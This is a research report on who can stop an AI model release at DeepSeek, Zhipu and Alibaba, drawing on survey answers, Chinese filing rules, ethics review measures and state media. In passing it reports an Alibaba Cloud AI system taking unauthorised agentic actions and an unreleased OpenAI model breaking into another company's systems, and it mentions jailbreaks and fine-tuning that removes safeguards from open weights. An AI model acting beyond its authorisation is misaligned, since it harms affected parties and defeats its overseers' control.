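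The dispute has little bearing on who can halt a model release. Concordia AI found the first five commitments unchanged, including the promises to designate a leader and to test before release. The revised Commitment VI adds a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk fields, and the new Commitment VII covers international cooperation, but neither gives anyone the power to halt a release.

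### Zhipu's answers to the 2026 survey

Zhipu has described its safety arrangements in more detail than DeepSeek or Alibaba. It was one of five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the Summer 2026 index, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not respond, and neither did two Western developers, xAI and Mistral.

The survey is easy to misread because the institute published the answers in a PDF table with a column for each company and some blank cells. Copying the text runs the columns together, so an answer can seem to belong to the wrong company. The table itself also contains at least one apparent error, an answer in OpenAI's column that discusses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model. Each of Zhipu's answers is therefore worth checking against the page layout and other parts of the index.

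| Answer | Why it appears to be Zhipu's | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A Safety Center with more than ten technical staff | The index's grading sheet repeats it under Zhipu's name | Very high |
| No published safety framework | The other four companies answered that they had one | Very high |
| No independent outside testing before release | The other four companies listed outside testers | Very high |
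| Tested rollback and an emergency plan with a named incident commander | It stands between OpenAI's answer and Anthropic's, where Zhipu's column is | High |
| A written duty to notify regulators about a model with unacceptable risk | Its position and line width fit Zhipu's column | Moderate |
| Formal risk rules for internal use, less strict than for public release | Its position fits, and the index credits Zhipu with reducing risks from internal use | Moderate |

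The Safety Center is the best candidate for the specialised team that Zhipu promised under Commitment I. Zhipu describes the centre's mission as "immediate product safety", including work on safety classifiers and preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). This work protects products that Zhipu intends to release. The description does not mention deciding whether to release them, and it does not name the centre's head or the person to whom the head reports.

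Zhipu's named incident commander comes closer to having the authority to halt a release. Zhipu selected all five elements of emergency response listed in the survey. These include the ability to roll back a deployed model worldwide within 12 hours, successfully tested in the past year, and a written plan with a threshold for declaring an emergency, a named commander and staff on duty around the clock. If the answers are accurate, someone at Zhipu can probably order a model withdrawn from its API or app at any hour.

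This power applies only after something has gone wrong, so the commander may have no role before a launch. It also works only on servers that Zhipu controls, so it would not reach downloaded GLM weights or models installed on customers' own machines. The survey does not name the commander, so an outsider cannot tell whether the post belongs to a senior executive or an on-call engineer.

The question about notifying regulators concerned models that exceed a company's "unacceptable-risk" threshold, which the survey defined as a level of risk that bars deployment under the company's own safety framework. If Zhipu has a written policy on reporting such models, as its answer may indicate, it should also have an unpublished threshold and someone with formal authority, or something close to it, to decide when a model has crossed it. But the employee who completed the form may have been thinking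 of the general duty to report incidents to the authorities and chosen the nearest option. The uncertainty about the column adds to the doubt.

Zhipu also answered that the model it released was the same version that had gone through its final safety tests. A developer that keeps changing a model after testing may release something that nobody has checked. In one particularly demanding kind of test, developers deliberately train a model to be good at something dangerous to see how bad it could become. Zhipu appears to have reported such tests only for deception and autonomous behaviour, not for biological weapons or hacking. This is a serious gap for a model with open weights, since anyone who downloads them can do the same training. It also means that a manager with full authority to cancel a launch might never receive the test result that would justify cancelling it.

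Zhipu commissioned no independent tests, so outsiders are also unlikely to warn of safety problems before a release, except through any testing that Chinese regulators require. The index found no clear whistleblowing channel at Zhipu, so an employee whose manager dismissed a warning would have no published way to take it to someone more senior.

The Future of Life Institute could not verify companies' answers and assumed they were truthful. Zhipu had an obvious interest in appearing well prepared, and it ticked every box on emergency response, which took no effort. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same question in their own words or with links to their policies. But Zhipu also gave several answers that a company trying only to look good would probably have avoided, such as that it had no framework and no outside testing.

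The survey answers are somewhat old. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The survey lists the much older GLM-4.6 as Zhipu's model, although some companies answered about newer models than the ones listed. The survey does not show how Zhipu decided to release GLM-5.2.

### What a missing framework means

Western frameworks show what DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba could reveal by publishing one. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's policy makes a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions, and the chief executive has the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can demand more testing or approve a model. These are the kind of designated safety leaders that Commitment I requires, but the frameworks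 also state their powers. Not every published framework does this, and xAI's does not define who makes deployment decisions.

Observers disagree somewhat about what the absence of a framework in China shows. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) cautioned that voluntary self-governance and information-sharing are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China also regulates advanced AI, so its companies have less need for their own policies. On this view, Zhipu or DeepSeek might have strict internal rules on releases but see no reason to publish them.

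Reviewers for the 2026 index were more critical of leaving everything to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity" about the gravest risks from highly advanced AI. Their criticism is persuasive because a regulator cannot respond to a test result that only the developer has seen. But it concerns the companies' strategy and does not show that nobody inside them can stop a model. The cultural explanation makes the lack of a framework weaker evidence that a company lacks controls, but it is not evidence that the controls exist.

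### DeepSeek's research papers

DeepSeek has no framework and did not respond to the survey, so its research papers are the main place where it discusses safety in its own words. The most relevant is its paper on the R1 reasoning model, published in Nature in September 2025. In it, DeepSeek acknowledges that users can trick R1 into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning ability makes such plans more workable. It also acknowledges that further training of a public model can weaken the model's built-in protections.

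In its Nature paper on R1, DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. It reported a better result when the model was combined with a separate risk control system that screens conversations. DeepSeek can run that system on its own app and API, but people who download the weights receive only the model. The paper does not identify who at DeepSeek accepted less protection for the open release than for the company's own service, or whether anyone objected. The assessment appeared eight months after the weights became public in January 2025, too late for outsiders to use it to influence the release.

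DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model lists contributors under "Business & Compliance", separately from the researchers and engineers. This is modest evidence that compliance staff took part in the project. They may have reviewed the model before release or handled contracts and data licences, but the credit does not specify their role or show that they could block the release.

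### Alibaba's two safety layers

The Future of Life Institute describes two safety layers at Alibaba, the Qwen team and the group's security team, but does not explain how they work together. Alibaba did not answer the survey, so this description must be based on other sources.

The description fits two different arrangements. If both teams have to approve a model, either can stop it, and one may catch a danger that the other overlooks. If the Qwen team makes the decision and the security team only protects the finished product, the security team adds protection but cannot halt a release.

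A safety incident mentioned in the index might help to tell them apart. Reviewers noted a case of "agentic behaviors without permission" at Alibaba Cloud, in which an AI system took actions nobody had authorised, and said the company had "properly addressed it". Somebody at Alibaba evidently had enough authority to deal with the problem. An account naming the team that intervened would be better evidence than the description of the two layers. However, the system was already running, and stopping a running system may need less seniority than cancelling a flagship launch.

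CAICT's 2026 report gives a reason to doubt that either team has much power over the rest of the company. Under a heading that translates roughly as "a small department can hardly move a large group", the report finds that AI safety in large companies usually belongs to one business department. That department struggles to coordinate the IT, research and development, and legal and compliance staff who are also involved in managing AI systems.

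CAICT is well placed to know this because it collects information from most of the large Chinese developers. It also promotes the AIIA commitments, so it has little reason to exaggerate the signatories' weaknesses. However, the remark is a generalisation that includes no company names or figures, and CAICT may have been thinking of banks and telecoms operators as much as model developers. The remark is also compatible with the index's account of Alibaba, where a security team outside the Qwen unit might be the kind of remedy a large company would try.

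If the observation applies to Alibaba, a safety leader's authority would depend on the leader's department. A leader inside Alibaba Token Hub, which now contains the Qwen laboratory and app, might be able to hold back the weights and the app but have to persuade the cloud business to delay the API. Eddie Wu runs both Token Hub and the cloud business, so he could settle a dispute between them.

The same problem is less likely at Zhipu and DeepSeek, which are far smaller and have fewer departments to coordinate. A safety leader there could probably reach the chief executive or founder within minutes, but at DeepSeek this would help only if the founder, Liang Wenfeng, agreed.

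## Regulatory filings and the state's power to stop a service

A safety leader at DeepSeek would need the agreement of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to stop a launch, but China's internet regulator, the CAC, can keep a chatbot from the Chinese public without his approval. The CAC's filing records are unusual among public sources because they concern individual AI services as well as the companies behind them.

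### How a chatbot reaches the Chinese public

Under Article 17 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the basic rule, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if it offers the public a generative AI service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, a law firm's filing guide by 王 and 杨, advises companies to read this phrase broadly. On that reading, almost any service that provides information to the public may count, so a general chatbot surely does.

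Chinese uses the same word, 备案, for two different filings, of which the algorithm filing is older. The Chinese central government's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) require a provider to report its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and other details within ten working days of starting the service. If the papers are complete, the CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to issue a filing number. The service may already be running by then, so this filing is not much use for delaying a launch.

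The second filing covers the model behind the service, and here officials can hold things up. The Guangzhou city government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the steps:

1. The company notifies the provincial office of the CAC and gets the filing form.
2. It assesses its own service, writes up the results and prepares test accounts for officials.
3. The provincial office reviews the papers and tests the service. If the service fails, the company corrects the papers or adjusts the model, then submits it again.
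4. The national CAC repeats the review and the testing. It issues a filing number if the service passes. If not, the company has to start a new filing.

A company that builds a public app on someone else's filed model can use an easier process, called registration, which doesn't require a safety assessment report. For both filing and registration, the applicant is the service provider, which may not be the model's developer.

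The CAC's power to hold back a launch is better documented in practice, through this procedure, than as formal legal authority. The April 2023 draft rules, translated by AGORA as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, required providers to submit a security assessment before offering a service to the public. Article 17 of the final rules requires an assessment but does not specify that it must come first. Legal scholars also disagree about what kind of legal act algorithm filing is, according to Liu Tianlong's *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025). A developer could argue that it may launch without a filing number, but it would have to make that argument to the CAC, which also inspects it.

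MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed the national filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. Digital Policy Alert counted another 48 in January and February 2026, and its *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports 72 more in March and April, which brings the total to 868. The CAC announces only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate how often it refuses one.

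The state's veto is probably strongest when a company first launches a service. After a change, a provider has ten working days to update its algorithm filing. Under the current national standard, it should also do a new in-house safety assessment for important model updates. Neither rule requires the CAC to test the new version first, though it may insist on this in practice. If Zhipu puts a new GLM model behind an app that already has a filing number, the only check before users see it might be Zhipu's own.

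### What the assessments test

Two documents describe the tests. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) comes from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a national standard based on it and took effect on 1 November 2025. The 2024 document was not legally binding, as Jia Kai points out in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑*, and its effect depended on how regulators and companies used it. The 2025 standard is also formally only recommended, but its stated purpose includes supporting the filing process, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble getting a filing number.

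Both documents list the same 31 risks. Seventeen cover discrimination and political or otherwise illegal content, such as inciting subversion. The others cover harm to individuals' rights, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

To test for these risks, a company writes at least 2,000 questions and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. The model passes if at least 90% of its answers contain none of the 31 risks. The company also asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It asks at least 300 more that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those.

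The 31 risks do not explicitly include help with biological weapons or hacking. An answer that explained how to grow a dangerous pathogen could count as "other content prohibited by laws", but a pass rate is a poor way to catch it, because a model that gave working instructions in one answer out of 1,000 would still score 99.9% if the rest were harmless. For a weapon, what matters most is whether the instructions would work, but the test only checks whether an answer contains forbidden material.

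Chapter 4 of the 2024 document tells providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and to focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. However, the required assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, and the 2025 standard does not repeat the passage.

A filing number is therefore fair evidence that officials were satisfied with how a chatbot handles prohibited content, but weak evidence that anyone checked for the danger the engineer finds on the evening before launch. Officials' own tests may go beyond the published standard, but they do not publish the questions.

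The Guangzhou guide requires companies to provide some test accounts with their extra content filters and some without. This requirement is more useful than the standards suggest because officials can see how the model behaves without those filters, which is closer to what people get when they download its weights.

### What companies submit and what the public sees

| Item | Submitted to officials | Published |
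|---|---|---|
| Name of the company and the service | Yes | Yes |
| Filing number | Issued by the CAC | Yes |
| The algorithm's basic principles, uses and purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Safety assessment report | Yes | No |
| Account of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security | Yes | No |
| Details of training data, blocked keywords and test questions | Yes | No |
| Test accounts with and without extra filters | Yes | No |

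The published half of a filing does not name anyone responsible for safety. The 2022 provisions require a company to assign specialised staff to algorithm security, but not to name one person as responsible. Their list of what a filing must contain does not mention a responsible person either, although it ends with "other such information". If a company does give officials a name, it most likely does so in its account of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security, which is not published.

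The 2024 document had a much more specific rule. When a company carried out its own assessment, at least three people in positions of responsibility had to sign the report:

- the legal representative
- the person with overall responsibility for the assessment, who had to be the company's main manager or its head of cybersecurity
- the person in charge of checking legality, who had to be the main manager or the head of legal affairs.

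This rule gave the legal representative a part in getting a service approved. If either DeepSeek company assessed a chatbot in-house under the rule while Pei Tian was its legal representative, Pei had to sign the report and could have delayed the filing by refusing. Liang could then have replaced Pei with someone more willing, so the delay might have been short.

The three-signature rule was also weaker than it sounds, because the legal representative could sign in two capacities and a company could avoid the rule by hiring an outside assessor. Signing a report makes someone answerable for its contents but does not give them the power to cancel the launch. The Standardization Administration of China left the signatures out of the 2025 standard. That standard requires a named person in charge of intellectual property in training data, whom assessors are supposed to interview, but it requires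 no comparable person for dangerous capabilities.

### Looking up DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba

Anyone can look up algorithm filings on the CAC's filing website, according to China Justice Observer, a legal information site. The CAC publishes a separate list of filed models on its main website. Providers must also display the algorithm filing number in their app or on their website, with a link to the published information, so the quickest way to find a filing is often to check the product itself.

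The most useful detail in an entry is the applicant's exact legal name, because it identifies the company that answers to the regulator for that service. An investigator can then look up that company in the company register.

An investigator looking for DeepSeek's filing would search for 深度求索 and check whether the applicant is the Beijing or the Hangzhou company. The Beijing company is more likely. It signed the AIIA commitments and is listed among the drafters of the 2025 standard, so it seems to handle much of DeepSeek's contact with the authorities. If it is the applicant, its registered officers, not the parent's, would be formally responsible for the filing.

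Zhipu's Chinese name is 智谱, and its consumer chatbot is 智谱清言. A search for "GLM" alone could miss the entry because a service can have a different name from its model. The applicant is probably Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, the listed parent. If so, the filing would name the company whose board and executives appear in Zhipu's stock exchange documents.

Alibaba's entries need more care because the applicant could be Alibaba Cloud or another subsidiary. The search terms are 通义 (Tongyi) and 千问 (Qwen). The date also matters, because an entry from before the March 2026 reorganisation may name a company that no longer runs the service.

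The standards can also list staff who deal with the regulator. Alibaba Cloud helped draft both standards, Zhipu helped with the 2024 one, and DeepSeek helped with the 2025 one. Each standard names its main drafters but does not give their employers. Matching those names to the three companies could identify people who know the tests well, but it would not show that they can stop a release.

### Powers to suspend a service after launch

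The authorities can inspect a service at any time, and the provider must explain its training data and algorithms if they ask. Under Article 21 of the 2023 measures, regulators first apply the penalties in existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning or order the provider to correct the problem by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or if the circumstances are serious. A chatbot that helped users build a weapon would surely count as serious, so regulators could suspend it without waiting for a deadline to pass.

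PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the final version of the Interim Measures removed the draft's fines and the power to end a service permanently. The 2022 provisions still allow fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which would have little effect on a company of Zhipu's size. They also let the CAC cancel a filing that a company obtained with false information, which would hurt the company far more than a fine.

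Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. They raised many fines and added an article on AI. The article supports research and calls for better ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it does not create an approval procedure for models. The law's toughest penalties, which include closing a website or app and revoking a business licence, apply mainly to companies that fail to protect their networks or to remove banned content.

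Separate measures for human-like AI companions took effect in July 2026, according to Han Kun Law Offices' *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a survey of Chinese AI regulation. A provider must send the provincial CAC office a safety assessment when it launches such a service, when new technology changes it substantially, or when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Ordinary question-answering and work assistants are exempt, so the rules would affect DeepSeek's or Zhipu's chatbot only if it offered a lasting emotional relationship. A broader AI law may follow, since China's main planning agency called in July for faster work on one, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026).

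App stores can also keep a service from the public. Since September 2025 they have had to check whether a new app generates content with AI and whether it labels that content properly. A store that finds a problem can reject the app without waiting for the CAC, though the developer could still offer the same model on its website.

### Ethics committees that can refuse a project

China's ethics review rules are more relevant than its filing rules to who at a developer can stop a release. The filing rules give power to officials, while the ethics review rules give some to a committee inside the company. The *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (Ministry of Science and Technology, 2023) require organisations working on AI to set up an ethics committee if their research touches ethically sensitive areas.

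More detailed measures for AI went out for comment in August 2025. Ten government departments have since issued the final trial version, as Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported on 3 April. It took effect when it was issued. Han Kun gives March as the starting date, which may be the date on the document.

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a newsletter article with an unofficial translation, concludes that every company developing AI must have an ethics review committee. That seems a little too strong, because the AI measures refer to the 2023 rules on who needs one, and a company without a committee can send its projects to an outside review centre. But DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba would struggle to argue that training a frontier model raises no sensitive questions.

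The committee has 30 days to approve an application, approve it with changes or reject it. At least five members must attend the meeting, including experts in AI, ethics and law. The committee can later suspend or terminate a project it has approved, and the head of the project must promptly report any change in the risks. No other Chinese rule discussed here gives a body inside a developer such clear formal authority to stop work on a model.

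In the bioweapon example, the engineer would tell the project's head, who would have to inform the committee. The committee could suspend the project, but probably not overnight. Even the measures' emergency procedure, which covers urgent situations such as public emergencies, allows up to 72 hours. The measures do not let a single member stop a project before the others meet.

The committee's independence is also uncertain. The company must ensure the committee can work independently, but it also sets up and funds the committee, and a project head who disputes a decision appeals to that same committee. At DeepSeek, members who rejected Liang's flagship model would be opposing the man who controls the company. The measures leave penalties to other laws and set none specifically for ignoring a committee's decision.

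Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. They include models able to influence public opinion or mobilise society, which could describe any popular chatbot. However, the measures let a company skip this review if the project already goes through a filing that checks for ethical compliance. The CAC filing may therefore replace the outside review for a consumer chatbot.

Companies must register their committees on a national platform and submit annual reports. These records would show whether DeepSeek and Zhipu have a committee and whether Alibaba uses the technology ethics committee it announced in 2022, but the measures do not require anyone to publish the records. The system is also new. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that the industry ministry was starting a pilot to work out how to carry out the reviews,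 so a company's committee may have done little so far.

### Open weights, foreign customers and internal use

The 2023 measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt companies that research, develop and use generative AI without offering it to that public. This leaves large gaps in their coverage of the four release decisions.

| Decision | 2023 generative AI measures | 2026 ethics measures |
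|---|---|---|
| Consumer app in China | Covered | Cover its development |
| API for services to the Chinese public | Covered | Cover its development |
| API only for customers abroad | Outside their scope | Cover development in China |
| Publishing weights | Not mentioned | Cover development, but have no separate rule on publication |
| Internal use | Exempt | May cover it as part of research and development |

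The filing rule is hardest to apply to open weights. The measures define a provider as someone who uses the technology to provide a service, and a person who runs GLM-5.2 on their own computer is not using a service from Zhipu. The more natural reading is that whoever hosts the model for the Chinese public has to file, and that uploading the weights needs no filing. On that reading, DeepSeek could publish a model's weights while its own app was still waiting for the CAC. One could still argue that a file anyone in China can download is a service to the Chinese public.

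The filing system still gives developers a reason to care what officials think of an open model. The 2024 document had a rule that providers building on another company's model must use one already on file. The 2025 standard has no such rule, but the shorter registration route is still open only to apps that use a filed model. A developer that wanted Chinese businesses to adopt its model would therefore want a filing number for it. This incentive is commercial, and a developer whose users were mostly abroad could ignore it.

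The CAC announced in July 2026 that seven services whose models run on users' phones had completed filing. These models are stored on the user's device, as downloaded weights are, but the 2025 standard requires the provider to activate the service through official channels and to send security updates when the phone is online. The provider keeps some control after release, though much less than it has over a model on its own servers.

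Because internal use is exempt, the CAC may not know a model exists until the company wants to offer it to the public. If a Chinese developer's unreleased model broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in summer 2026, officials would have no filing to refuse. The ethics measures are more promising because they apply to research and development. A committee could in principle suspend a project months before launch, but only if the project's head applied for a review or reported the danger.

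### AI services that authorities have stopped

The largest documented action is a CAC campaign against abuses of AI. In its first phase, the campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree's July 2026 bulletin. "Dealt with" (处置) may mean anything from a warning to removal. Fewer than 900 models had been filed by April, so most of these products cannot have been filed models. The figure is not evidence that the CAC has ever stopped a major developer's model.

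An earlier case shows how a private company can enforce the state's rules. Han Kun Law Offices' *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) describes how a leading app store operator announced on 31 July 2023 that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services. The operator told developers that their apps lacked the licences required in China. The 2023 measures had not yet taken effect, and the operator relied on older rules about synthetic content.

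In June 2025 the Financial Times reported the best-known delay. Citing unnamed people, it said the trade conflict with the United States had led the CAC to hold up AI features that Apple and Alibaba had developed for iPhones in China. If the report is right, the CAC can delay a service for reasons unrelated to the model, and a long wait does not necessarily mean that officials found a danger.

Italy issued an order against DeepSeek's app in January 2025. The next month, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of the app in South Korea after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns, and it restored them about two months later. Both cases concerned personal data, and the model's weights remained available throughout. The Korean case shows that someone at DeepSeek could withdraw a product from a whole country at short notice, but neither the company nor the regulator has publicly named that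 person.

There is no well-documented case of the CAC blocking a flagship model from DeepSeek or Zhipu, but a block would leave little public trace. A company that fails the provincial tests adjusts its model and applies again. Neither it nor the regulator has to announce the failure, so the delay would look like an ordinary late launch. Officials can also tell a company informally what they want, without refusing a filing.

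Even a documented refusal would reveal little about authority inside the company. When the CAC withholds a number, nobody at the company can lawfully launch the app, so the refusal doesn't show who could have stopped the launch alone. The person who tells staff to comply may be a compliance manager with little influence over launch decisions.

The state's veto also depends on what officials know. The 2023 measures require providers to report illegal content they discover, but set out no procedure for reporting a dangerous capability in an unreleased model. Zhipu may have a written policy of notifying regulators about such a model, but someone at the company would still first have to decide that the capability was serious enough to report.

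## State media and official meetings as evidence

Informal requests from officials are not recorded in a filing system, so investigators also read state media reports on meetings between leaders and company founders. These reports are good evidence of which companies the leadership favours, but they rarely cover who decides on a model release.

### How to read an official report

On 13 July 2026 Premier Li Qiang met a group of economists and business leaders, and Xinhua, the state news agency, published a short report. An investigator could read it, or any report like it, in five steps:

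1. **Identify the outlet's owner.** Xinhua belongs to the central government, and CCTV is part of the state-owned China Media Group. People's Daily is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, and provincial Party committees run papers such as Zhejiang Daily. The masthead often gives the owner. For example, 王 (2026), in *李强出席2026年夏季达沃斯论坛工商界代表座谈会*, covers another of Li's meetings for the magazine Banyuetan, which Xinhua runs on behalf of the Party's Publicity Department. The article came from Xinhua's website, so the two outlets count as one source.
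2. **Separate quotation from summary.** Xinhua's Chinese report on the July meeting lists eight speakers, then gives them a single opinion introduced by 大家认为 ("everyone held"). It adds that they made suggestions about economic problems, but none of the suggestions appears. One speaker could have criticised AI policy without readers ever learning of it.
3. **Find out who the named people are.** Xinhua gave the eight names without job titles. 蒋 (2026), in *这场总理座谈会上的8位“座上宾”，分别是谁？*, supplied the titles for the news site The Paper. Four were experts and four were executives, none of them from DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba. Xinhua's list ends with 等, which can mean "and others", so it may be incomplete.
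4. **Compare the Chinese and English versions.** The English version often omits names. In January 2026, the caption in Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs symposium to solicit opinions on draft gov't work report* (2026) listed only the sectors that the premier's guests came from.
5. **Note who speaks, who appears only in pictures and where people sit.** These details are evidence of rank and favour.

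A photograph of a founder with the premier shows access, but it does not show that anyone instructed the company. To show that, a source would have to identify who gave the instruction, who received it and what the company had to do. The account would be stronger if the company's behaviour changed soon afterwards.

### Liang Wenfeng's meetings with Li Qiang and Xi Jinping

Liang Wenfeng, who controls nearly all the votes in DeepSeek, attended a symposium on 20 January 2025 where Premier Li Qiang sought opinions on a draft of the government's annual work report. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek founder becomes a guest* translates CCTV's report, which lists Liang fourth among nine speakers. The others included bankers, a university's Party secretary and a champion gymnast.

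Xinhua's English report, *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), names none of the nine. Unlike the translated CCTV report, it includes Li's request to his guests. He hoped they would work hard in their fields, report on public opinion and suggest more policies. This is the only request in either report, and it has nothing to do with releasing models.

DeepSeek released its R1 model on the same day. According to Geopolitechs, Liang "had the company release" it around noon and then left for the symposium. Taken literally, this would be direct evidence that he ordered a flagship launch, but Geopolitechs gives no source and may have chosen the words loosely. If the timing is right, nothing Li said that afternoon could have prompted the release, though officials may have known about it beforehand.

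The invitation was a mark of favour for Liang, but leaders of other AI companies have also been invited. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, spoke at the equivalent meeting in January 2024, according to 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily), and MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, spoke in January 2026. In *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan at Symposium*, Zhang Yushuo calls Yan the second representative of an AI company to attend, after Liang, which seems to leave out Baidu. Another speaker in 2026 was Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, the institute that follows up on the AIIA safety commitments. Yu had a chance to raise model safety with the premier, but the published account does not separate his remarks from those of the other speakers.

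Liang also attended a meeting between Xi Jinping and private entrepreneurs on 17 February 2025, but the main Xinhua reports do not mention him. Xinhua's *Xi attends symposium on private enterprises, delivers speech* (2025), a brief English notice, names no entrepreneurs. Other reports by CCTV and Xinhua named six entrepreneurs who spoke; Liang was not among them. The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi* based its confirmation on a post by Yuyuantantian, a social media account of China Media Group.

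*Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma* (Gordon, 2025) describes how Chinese commentators studied the pictures and even drew seating charts to work out which companies the leadership favoured most. A good seat may well reflect favour, but it is weak evidence of who holds power inside a company. Alibaba's best-known guest was its founder, Jack Ma, but its chief executive was Eddie Wu, so anyone who used the guest list to work out who controls Qwen releases would probably have picked the wrong person.

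Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025) lists Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies represented, but not Zhipu. The list is incomplete, so Zhipu's omission is weak evidence that it was absent and even weaker evidence that it was out of favour.

### Liang's absence and DeepSeek's other speakers

Liang has rarely appeared in public since the meeting with Xi, according to an April 2026 report in the South China Morning Post that Digital Today, a Korean technology site, relayed. His low profile does not rule out a role in approving or stopping launches, and he has kept working. He reportedly spent nearly four hours with investors at a closed meeting in May 2026. In September, the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 (Anue) reported on a new DeepSeek paper about training AI agents that listed him among more than 130 authors.

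Chen Deli, a senior researcher, has become the company's most visible representative. In November 2025 he took Liang's place at a state-backed industry event, where he appeared on stage with executives from other companies. He warned that AI could eventually automate most jobs, and he wanted developers to sound the alarm early about the occupations most at risk. He also posted about the V4 model on his personal X account soon after its launch in April 2026. (Digital Today spells his name "Chen Deri", so it is safer to search for the Chinese name, 陈德里.)

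Chen has worked on V3, R1 and V4 and worries publicly about the effects of AI, so he might well object to a dangerous release. But sending him on stage shows only that DeepSeek trusts him to speak for the company. Other staff speak publicly too. Yicai's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* quotes a research engineer, Gao Xi, on why the company published some of its software.

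Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek was also due to brief the UN Security Council on AI risks in September 2026, alongside OpenAI and other developers.

| Event | What it supports about political standing | What it supports about who can halt a release |
|---|---|---|
| Li's symposium, January 2025 | Strong evidence that the government valued DeepSeek | Almost nothing, as the subject was economic policy |
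| Xi's meeting, February 2025 | Strong evidence of favour at the highest level | Nothing, as no report describes Liang speaking |
| Liang's absence since then | Unclear, as he may simply prefer privacy | Nothing, as he was still active in the company |
| Chen's appearance, November 2025 | Modest evidence that the organisers wanted DeepSeek there | Very little, as a speaker need not be a decision-maker |
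| Planned UN briefing, September 2026 | Fairly good evidence of international standing | Nothing about any individual |

The Jamestown Foundation treats the symposium with Li as one in a series of official endorsements of Liang's companies. It found no evidence for online rumours that the Chinese Academy of Sciences was behind DeepSeek. The rumours drew on the location of DeepSeek's Beijing office, next to one of the academy's institutes.

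Political standing could still matter indirectly. A district official would probably hesitate to pressure a founder who had met Xi. Liang would find a request from the central leadership much harder to ignore, particularly now that he could lose the favour it has publicly shown him.

### A leaked account of how DeepSeek decides

The most detailed description of decision-making at DeepSeek comes from a leaked transcript of Liang's May 2026 meeting with investors. It spread on Chinese social media that July. Gelonghui, a Chinese investment site, hosts a version with a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter about China, translated a version that the transcript's Chinese compilers had lightly edited.

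The transcript is probably genuine in substance. According to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026), the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily obtained a record of the meeting and had it verified by an institution involved in the investment. Feng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek did not confirm it. The exact wording is less reliable because Gelonghui's text looks like an automatic transcription, with "Office" in places where Liang most likely meant Opus, a family of Anthropic models.

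In the transcript, Liang says he looks for consensus among staff rather than deciding everything alone, and can push through only what they already support. He also says that researchers at DeepSeek choose some projects themselves, while the company organises others from the top down, such as the release of V4.

If this is accurate, Liang or someone close to him starts a release but needs the staff to cooperate, so a group of senior researchers could probably delay one by refusing. Liang also says keeping the team together is the only interest on which the company cannot compromise, which would give such a group more influence. He recalls that the team was unhappy about the high initial price of a model and delighted when he cut it to a quarter. The staff's feelings seem to have mattered, but Liang made the decision.

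Liang was trying to attract investors, so he had a reason to describe a harmonious company. He said he was comfortable with a new version every two or three months and that DeepSeek's strongest models would probably be open. He mentioned neither a safety check before release nor official approval. Nobody at the meeting asked about either, so the omission is only weak evidence that neither exists.

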